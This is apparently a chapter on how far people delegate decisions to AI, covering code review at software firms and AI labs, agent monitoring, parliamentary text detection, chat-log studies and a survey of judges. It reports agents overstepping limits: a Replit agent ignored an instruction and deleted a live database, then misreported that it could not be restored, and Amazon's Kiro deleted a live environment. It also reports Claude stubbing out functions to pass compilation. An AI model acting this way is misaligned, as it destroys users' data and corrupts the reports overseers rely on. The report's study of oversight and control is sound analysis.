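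In that case the court was the last check, and it caught the errors. If a clerk had drafted the ruling with AI, as Wingate's did, and nobody had reviewed the draft, that check would have been lost too. Passive loss of control in a court would probably look like this, with each participant assuming that somebody else had read the cases. Larger fines might prevent it by making lawyers check their citations, but courts can impose fines only while somebody still catches the errors.

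### Poor arguments that nobody can trace

Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge whom Lee quotes, said that fake citations at least "can be spotted". A model's poor choice of argument can go unnoticed. Suppose the model advises the widow's lawyer to argue that the pensions office miscalculated her client's income, when the stronger argument is that the office ignored its own deadline. Every case in the brief is real and every quotation is accurate. The widow loses, and neither she nor her lawyer learns that there was a better argument.

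The outside checks that catch invented citations work badly for poor or missed arguments. The opposing lawyer gains by exposing a fake case but has no reason to mention an argument the widow's side missed, and the judge mostly considers the arguments the parties make. Lawyers also choose poor arguments without AI, so a reader who noticed the mistake could not tell whether AI caused it. To find out whether models make lawyers' arguments worse, researchers would have to compare briefs written with and without AI, and have experts judge the reasoning without knowing which was which.

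Charlotin is testing a program that finds hallucinations before lawyers file, and other developers offer similar tools. If these work well, invented citations could become rare even as lawyers hand over more of their reasoning. A drop in Charlotin's count would therefore not show that lawyers had gone back to reading the cases.

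## Programmers and AI laboratories: cases and company records

Software companies keep fuller records of delegation than courts do. The systems that store their code record who proposed each change, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. Unlike Charlotin's list, which contains only filings that went wrong, these logs include changes that went well, so researchers can calculate how often people check a model's work.

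### From suggested lines to whole changes

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot in 2021, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. She saw each suggestion before it became part of the program, and could accept it with one key press or ignore it. A coding agent such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, starts from a request. It reads the existing files, writes the change, runs tests, corrects what fails and submits the result.

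Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the code their team shares. Suppose the programmer at the pensions office has an agent correct the software that miscounts widows' pensions. A careful team then does the following:

1. Automatic tests run the software on prepared cases, such as a widow with two pensions, and compare the results with the right answers.
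2. A colleague reads every line that the change adds or removes, and asks whether it does what the programmer wanted and whether it could break anything else.
3. The colleague writes comments, and the programmer answers them or revises the change.
4. The colleague approves the change, and somebody merges it into the shared code.

If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert it, which restores the earlier lines. The tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so they cannot replace reading the code. The reviewer also learns how the software works, and the office will need that knowledge if the programmer leaves.

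A line of code suggested by an AI model is a draft, the second level of delegation. An agent can complete a pull request before anyone has read it, so the level of delegation depends on how people review it. If a colleague approves it after a glance, the agent has made the decision and a person has signed off. If the change merges automatically, nobody has reviewed it.

### What the companies' figures count

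Google stated in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Decoder's headline gives a higher figure, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Both companies sell coding tools and measured their own use of AI.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show what share of the decisions it makes. The pensions programmer might spend a day working out how to treat pensions that arrive late, explain the answer to an agent in three sentences and receive 200 lines of code. AI wrote all of that code, but she made the important decision. She could also type "fix the widows' pensions" and leave the agent to decide what that means. Both cases would look the same in the companies' figures.

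The share can also rise without people writing any less. If a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand and agents add another 4,000, AI's share is 80%. The share also doesn't measure whether the extra code is useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

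AI companies are also unusual in how much of their code AI writes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Other agents add to that share, but it is still far below the 80% Anthropic reports.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The company did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools.

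The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then it was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

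Code review changed more than the goal implied. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. AI reviewers filled most of the gap, going from about 19% of changes at first to about 84% by the end. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

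The next table applies these percentages to every 100 changes the company used to make.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

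### Review time per change

He and his colleagues counted reviews but didn't measure how long people spent reading. To estimate roughly how much reading time there could have been, suppose a reviewer used to spend 10 hours a week on 20 changes, or 30 minutes on each.

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 68/89). There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each now has about 1.6 times as many changes to review, or 32 a week. If a reviewer still has 10 hours a week for reviews, each change gets 19 minutes.

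The changes also grew longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. The reviewer used to have 51 seconds for each line and now has 19. To spend as long on each line as before, she would need more than 27 hours a week, which would leave her little time to write software.

Human reviewers may have spent some extra hours reviewing, and AI reviewers may have saved them time by catching routine faults. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, but that includes time spent waiting for someone to come back to them.

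Among changes by the same developer in the same month, and after allowing for size, AI-authored ones were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. This does not support the suspicion that reviewers trusted AI-authored changes too much. Code seems to have been checked less thoroughly because there was so much more of it, rather than because of automation bias, so telling reviewers to be more skeptical would not solve the problem.

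*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar across 224 organizations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a minority of prolific contributors seems to account for it.

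The contributors whom the analysis classes as fleet operators had much lower review rates. In early 2024, before agents were in use, other people reviewed about half of their changes. That share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout. Fleet operators' changes were reviewed less often than their colleagues' even before they had agents, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

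Recorded review is rarer in open-source software, which anyone may read and propose changes to. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026). They found no recorded review for 61%, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. They note that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share that nobody checked.

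*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that people made with AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little standing in a project got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true of changes people made without AI. Maintainers ordinarily have more reason to check newcomers' work, because newcomers know the code less well.

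### What flat revert rates can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. That share should have risen if thinner review had let many more serious faults through, so the decline is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

A steady revert rate is limited evidence that the code is as good as before, because somebody has to notice a fault before the team can revert the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of changes fail visibly and are reverted, while another 1% contain a fault that nobody notices for a year. Out of 1,000 changes, the team reverts 20 and misses 10. If output then grows to 3,100 changes and the share with hidden faults rises to 3%, the team reverts 62 and misses 93. The revert rate is still 2%, but there are about nine times as many hidden faults.

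Teams also repair faulty code with a new change instead of reverting it. At the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many changes overall. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

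A revert rate also doesn't measure whether anyone still understands the code. A program that works has a revert rate of zero even if nobody on the team can explain it, and the problem appears only when somebody needs to change it.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat too, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that were not merged into the shared code therefore rose from 9% to 15%. Somebody was probably still rejecting some changes, but developers also abandon changes for other reasons.

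### How much freedom users give coding agents

Users can check an agent while it works, as well as review its pull request at the end. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can let it approve its own actions.

In an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of a coding agent turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

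These users seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which could make oversight better or worse. An interruption at least shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment. In Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the shift looks like trust building steadily. Selection may also contribute, because people who distrusted the agent are less likely to have used it 750 times.

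A typical stretch of an agent's work between two messages from the user lasted about 45 seconds, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Agents can now do much longer tasks, so these durations are probably out of date.

Asking the user to approve every action also works poorly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and someone who has to click "OK" every few steps for that long will soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic therefore introduced an auto mode, in which a model screens the agent's actions in place of the user. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about AI tools, agrees that this is better than constant approval requests, but noted that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action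 in 11% of cases.

### Two agents that did damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

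Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate the database an agent works on from the live one. Lemkin had given his instruction only in conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent's false statement about the backup was arguably more dangerous than the deletion, because a more trusting user would have given up on recovering the data.

The other case was at Amazon. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers there had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. This caused a 13-hour outage of a service that customers in one part of China used to track their cloud costs.

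Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than he should have had and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. A person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment, but would probably have hesitated. The permissions were dangerous partly because an agent could use them without hesitating. Amazon then required a second person to review such access.

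Both agents were working at the fourth level, where the damage comes before the review. Both companies recovered within about a day because they had backups or a way to rebuild, and people who knew how to use them. They responded by restricting what agents could do. Neither case came near a point of no return, but each recovery depended on something the agent had not been able to destroy.

### One engineer and a million lines

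Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) describes the translation in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reason to present the result well, but he is also frank about what went wrong.

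The translation took 11 days. At its peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, together writing about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and that the computing cost around $165,000.

He could not have read it all. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, a million lines would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. He relied on three other checks:

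1. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They received only the change itself, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
2. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, had to pass on every type of computer Bun supports. Sumner confirmed that they were really running.
3. He read many passages side by side with the old version, and examined whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

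When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, the copies started undoing each other's work with commands that reset shared files, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He found that instructions weren't enough to isolate tests that could overwhelm the machine, so he set technical limits.

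Nineteen known faults got through, and his team has fixed them all. In one, a line looked the same in both languages, but Rust leaves such lines out of the version that users receive. The developers' version worked, so an ordinary test could miss the fault. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic began using it in Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy.

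It is hard to call this a loss of human control, because Sumner set the aim, knew the old code thoroughly and had tests that people had built up over years. The new code follows the old so closely that anyone who understood one can understand the other. He also points out that Claude made it possible for a project like Bun to reverse its choice of programming language, which it could not do before.

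Those conditions will not always hold. The tests were a reliable check because Bun already existed and the new version only had to behave like it. For a new program, someone has to decide what counts as correct, and an agent may write both the code and the tests. The AI reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code. Separate instructions remove any reason to favor the first draft, but the reviewers could still miss the errors that model tends to miss.

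### When the work produces the next model

AI laboratories use agents for much the same programming as other companies, but some of that work goes into building the next AI model. If an agent introduces a fault into the pensions software, the office can correct it, and the fault doesn't affect the agent. A fault in the code that trains or tests a model can leave a fault in the model itself, which will then help write the code for its successor. Researchers may find the fault harder to recognize after several generations of models, particularly if they use the same models to look for it.

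Delegation to AI at a laboratory can affect all three of the conditions that Bengio and colleagues name for active loss of control at once. It can make the next model more capable, give it a harmful tendency that nobody intended, and give it access to the systems meant to contain it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's warning that AI's growing part in AI development could make the resulting systems harder for people to understand or control.

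In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development it delegates to AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

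Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so almost all of the increase came within about five months. AI led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work had reached AL5.

"Leads" corresponds roughly to the third level of delegation. How much control people keep depends on what "supervises" means in practice, which the index does not measure. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. The trend is probably real, since rating errors alone are unlikely to produce such a large change, but the exact percentage is much less reliable.

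The same publication described how Anthropic monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which were at work at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month with over a billion decisions. A second system examined records afterward and sent about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

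The employees who supervise individual agents see much more than those 50 records, but the people who look for dangerous behavior across the whole company mostly see what AI systems have selected for them. If those systems missed a certain kind of misbehavior, people reading 50 records a week would be unlikely to notice it. Anthropic could test for this by having people read some randomly chosen records.

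### The pressure to check less

The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company compares this to Amdahl's law. According to that law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of the time it took before. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 70 go to writing code and 30 to reviewing it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 30 + 7 = 37 hours. Making the writing instant would save only another seven hours. Review now takes up four fifths of the project, so a company that wants to go much faster has to review faster or review less.

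Another Anthropic report, from October 2026, indicates how strong this incentive is. Agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This is evidence that employees still direct the work, but it also means that sessions could take about a fifth of the time if nobody had to answer. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

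Junior staff also fell as a share of Anthropic's technical hires, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% later. The company tripled in size within a year, so it may well employ more junior engineers than before. But if other companies also cut the junior share of their hiring while growing more slowly, fewer people will get the years of practice that supervising agents requires, and studies of programmers' skills give some reason to think this matters.

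### How much faster the research goes

Delegating more work to agents does not necessarily speed it up, since the tasks they take on may not have been slowing it down. In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached a higher estimate in November after working with the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

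On Anthropic's index of test results, the speedup was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the improvement to the use of AI in research and development rather than to growth in computing power, but considered that share very uncertain. The index may exaggerate progress because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed much higher, up to 12 times for their own work.

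METR also found that Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, although it saw signs that autonomous work could soon matter more. AI so far appears to have sped up research that people direct, and METR did not find that the laboratory depends on autonomous research.

Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company also plans to give outside evaluators access inside the company comparable to its employees'. They would be able to see how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads, but the public would learn only what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

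## How common delegation is: text analysis, chat logs and surveys

Few workplaces outside software companies log who wrote each line, so researchers have estimated how common delegation is there by searching published texts for wording typical of AI, analyzing people's conversations with models, and conducting surveys. The most careful of these studies cover two parliaments, Claude users, and American federal judges.

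### AI wording in two parliaments

In many experiments, readers do little better than guess when asked to identify AI-written text. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a program to identify it. They applied the program to ministers' written statements to the British Parliament and to motions (members' proposals) in the Swedish Parliament.

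The program needed examples of both human and AI writing. For the human examples, Suvanto and colleagues took 1,400 texts in each language written before ChatGPT. To make the AI examples, they had Google's Gemini summarize each text, then had a model write a full text from the summary alone. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the English ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the rest.

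The program, called a classifier, gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighboring words. It starts from how often the word occurs in the two sets of examples:

w = (AI count − human count) / (AI count + human count)

A word that occurs 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. The classifier adds up the weights of everything in a new text, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI-generated if the total is zero or more.

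Anyone can therefore see why it flagged a text. One AI-written sentence about British foreign policy scored 13.6. "United Kingdom" raised the score because people more often write "UK", but changing it lowered the score only to 8.8, and several more substitutions lowered it only to 2.9. Gemini got the score just below zero when asked to make the sentence sound more human, so a politician's staff could hide their use of AI if they tried.

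Suvanto and colleagues ran the classifier on 4,209 British statements from 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish motions from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They scored each text as a whole, then scored its paragraphs and counted the text if at least one looked AI-generated. In the paragraph test, they skipped paragraphs under 30 words and those with scores too close to zero to be reliable. The table gives the share of texts the classifier flagged.

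| Britain | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Sweden | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | | | |

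ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly everything the classifier flagged in the top row is a mistake. That row gives the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the classifier wrongly flags. For whole texts, the rate corresponds to one text in each country.

The British jump in 2026 is based on few texts. If ministers made statements at an even pace, they made about 260 in the first four months of 2026, of which the classifier flagged five or six as a whole and about 40 for at least one paragraph. With a sample this small, and allowing for chance alone, the underlying share of statements with a flagged paragraph could be between about 11% and 20%. Even the low end of that range is above the 2025 rate.

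In Sweden the two rates are fairly close, which suggests that members who use AI often let it write most of the motion. In Britain they are far apart, which could mean that officials paste AI paragraphs into statements they otherwise write themselves. Suvanto and colleagues warn against comparing the countries directly, because AI text may be easier to detect in one language than in the other.

### From the detected share to the true share

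The share of texts that a classifier flags is not the share that contains AI writing. Some flagged texts are human, and the classifier misses some AI ones. If p is the true share, then

detected share = p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of AI texts that the classifier catches. Solving for p gives

p = (detected share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

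The accuracy that Suvanto and colleagues report implies that their classifier caught about 97% of the AI-written English paragraphs in its test. With that figure, the estimate for British statements in 2026 is

p = (0.1545 − 0.0235) / (0.97 − 0.0235) ≈ 0.138

Out of 1,000 statements, about 138 would contain AI writing. The classifier would catch 134 of these and wrongly flag 20 of the other 862, which adds up to the 154 or so that it flagged.

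But 97% is probably too high for real statements. The test paragraphs came straight from a model, whereas an official may rewrite half of what ChatGPT gives her. The classifier also skips paragraphs that are short or ambiguous. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on this.

| British statements | Flagged | True share if the classifier catches 97% | True share if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
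| 2022 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 15.5% | 13.8% | 27.5% |

The formula gives a share of at least 1.2% for 2022, but the true share should be close to zero, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. The false-positive rate must have risen, perhaps because ministers were writing about new subjects. It could change again if the government changes or if officials pick up AI phrases from what they read. The estimate for 2023 could therefore be mostly error. An error of one or two percentage points matters much less in 2026, when the classifier flagged more than 15%.

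The same calculation for Swedish motions in 2025–26 gives a true share of about 9% if the classifier detects nearly all AI writing and 17% if it detects half. AI therefore seems to have written part of a substantial minority of these texts in both countries by early 2026.

### Why AI wording is weak evidence about decisions

Like the code shares that companies report, the share of texts with AI wording does not show who made the decisions. If a member of the Riksdag decides to propose free school breakfasts, lists her three reasons and has Gemini write them up, the classifier will flag the motion even though she made all the substantive decisions. Suvanto and colleagues had models write the AI examples from summaries because they thought politicians would plausibly use AI this way.

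Conversely, a model can make a decision without leaving a trace in the text. A minister could ask a model what the income limit for the heating allowance should be, accept the answer and announce it in a statement. If an official writes the statement by hand, the classifier would find nothing in it. The share of AI-written text that the classifier detects could therefore be far above or far below the share of decisions that models make.

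A Swedish motion is a request that parliament can refuse, so other people still consider it. A British written statement, by contrast, often announces a decision the government has already made, so an AI-written paragraph in it can misstate the policy but usually comes too late to have determined it.

### Tasks handed over whole and tasks done jointly

Conversations with a model show what the person asked for, which a finished text does not. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into two types. In automation, the user hands over a whole task, while in augmentation the user works on it with Claude, for example by revising a draft over several rounds or asking for feedback.

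The split has hardly changed on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that 53% of conversations were joint work in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025. The February figure covers only one week, from the 5th to the 12th (Anthropic, 2026).

Businesses whose own software sends requests to Claude delegate much more than Claude.ai users do. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. This is partly because nobody is there to reply when a program sends a thousand invoices to a model overnight. The automated share of business use fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how Anthropic classified the work, so it is not evidence that businesses took tasks back.

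These shares are a poor measure of who makes decisions. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of full automation. The user delegates the whole task but few decisions, because the original text determines most of the translation. But a lawyer who asks Claude in 20 messages which argument to lead with, and follows its advice each time, counts as working jointly with it.

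Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) offers a better measure. It rates how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations, calculations and answers to questions score lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest, because the user describes the result in general terms and leaves many choices to Claude.

People leave more to Claude when they use the coding agent Claude Code than when they chat, for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared. The average difference is 0.37 points. About two thirds of it is because people delegate more when doing the same kind of task, and the rest is because they use the agent for different work. For example, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds with Claude in a chat, but only one human instruction in Claude Code.

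Among people using the same model, Sonnet, Claude Code users still delegated more, by 0.26 points. The design of the tool therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, even though Claude Code users also run stronger models more often. If so, delegation can grow because employers replace chatbots with agents, without anyone deciding to trust the model more.

Users stay more involved in some valuable work. They sent about 1.5 times as many messages in conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations as in conversations about tasks from the worst-paid ones, and Claude's replies were about a third longer. Anthropic suggests that AI is assisting people in this work more than replacing them. That is plausible, but a long conversation can also be a series of requests whose answers nobody checks.

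### Conversations that could weaken a person's own judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for something closer to a loss of control in individual lives. The study came mostly from Anthropic, but Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also took part.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each:

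- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands over moral judgments, for instance by asking Claude whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over actions or decisions that depend on their values, such as whether to end a relationship and what to write in the message.

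One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. Nobody at Anthropic read the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of them.

Claude showed severe potential for distorting reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe case were rarer. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development.

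The low figure for software does not show that programmers rarely delegate decisions, because the rating instructions place technical tasks under "none" and the screening removed purely technical conversations. If the programmer at the pensions office lets Claude decide how to treat late payments, the study will probably not count it, although the decision affects thousands of widows. The study may well count one of those widows asking Claude whether to drop her appeal and sending the letter it writes.

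Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018% (about 270 conversations), users had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These are minimum figures, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

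A few users said they could not cope without Claude. The analysis of dependence used 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of it, about 0.25% of the sample if these were all the conversations with such signs. Some of these users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. They were often in serious distress, so their dependence is weak evidence of whether a law firm or a ministry could do without AI.

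The problem seems to have grown. Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users rated them with a thumbs up or down. Among more than 500,000 of these, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics can't explain all of the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users also have fewer ordinary failures to report, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

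### What federal judges say they do

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges, whereas surveys about AI often recruit whoever is willing to answer. In December 2025, the researchers emailed 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, and 112 responded. Linna believes this is the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample (Northwestern University, *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools*, 2026).

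The judges surveyed reported how often they used each of 12 tools at work, including ChatGPT and Westlaw's AI research features. About 62% used at least one, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common was Westlaw's AI research, which 38% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 29%.

Judges also reported what they used AI for. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 16%. Five of the 110 judges who answered said they used AI to "inform decisions", two to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and two to "make decisions". The survey did not define "make decisions", so those two judges may have meant anything from issuing a ruling to setting a hearing date. Two responses are also too few for a firm estimate of how many federal judges use AI this way. The result is compatible with anywhere from four to 110 judges nationwide.

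Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of up to nine points for the larger percentages, but this covers only random sampling error. More than three quarters of the judges they contacted didn't respond, and these judges may differ from those who did. If none of them used AI, the share of AI users among all those contacted would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 62% figure is much less certain than the margin of error suggests.

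Judges differ widely in whether they let their staff use AI. About 20% formally ban it in their chambers and 18% discourage it, while a third permit or encourage it and 24% have no official policy. About 45% said court administrators had offered them no AI training.

In written comments, one judge, who has between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, thought it unlikely that they would notice an invented case unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. Another had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A third reported that a law clerk, after finishing a memo, had asked an AI tool the same question out of curiosity, and that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Several worried that judges and clerks would lose their legal research and analysis skills if they stopped practicing them.

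These judges are mostly cautious, and their answers give little support to the idea that AI already decides federal cases. Their answers are also consistent with the known AI-related errors in federal rulings, which came from an intern's research and a clerk's draft, not from a judge asking a model for a verdict. The survey is less informative about checking because it measured how often judges use AI, not how often they verify its answers.

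### Where reports and records disagree

Even within one survey, people gave inconsistent accounts of their own use. 38% of judges answered "never" for every tool on the list, but 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work" when asked about purposes. Fifteen judges ticked that box after naming a tool they used, including three who used one every week. They had been promised confidentiality and had little reason to lie. They may not have counted occasional use, or may not think of a search feature inside Westlaw as AI. If Jaitley and colleagues had asked only about purposes, they would have reported that half of federal judges use AI, instead of more than 60%.

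Judges know even less about their staff's use of AI. About 45% said nobody else in their chambers used it, but some admitted they were not sure. The New Jersey judge whose intern used ChatGPT despite his ban would presumably have said in good faith that nobody did.

Suvanto and colleagues searched the statements and motions for words such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", read each text that contained one, and found no acknowledgment that AI had helped to write it. An estimate based on disclosures alone would therefore have put AI use in these parliaments at zero. The guidelines that recommend disclosure are not binding, and someone who used AI to polish a paragraph may see nothing to disclose.

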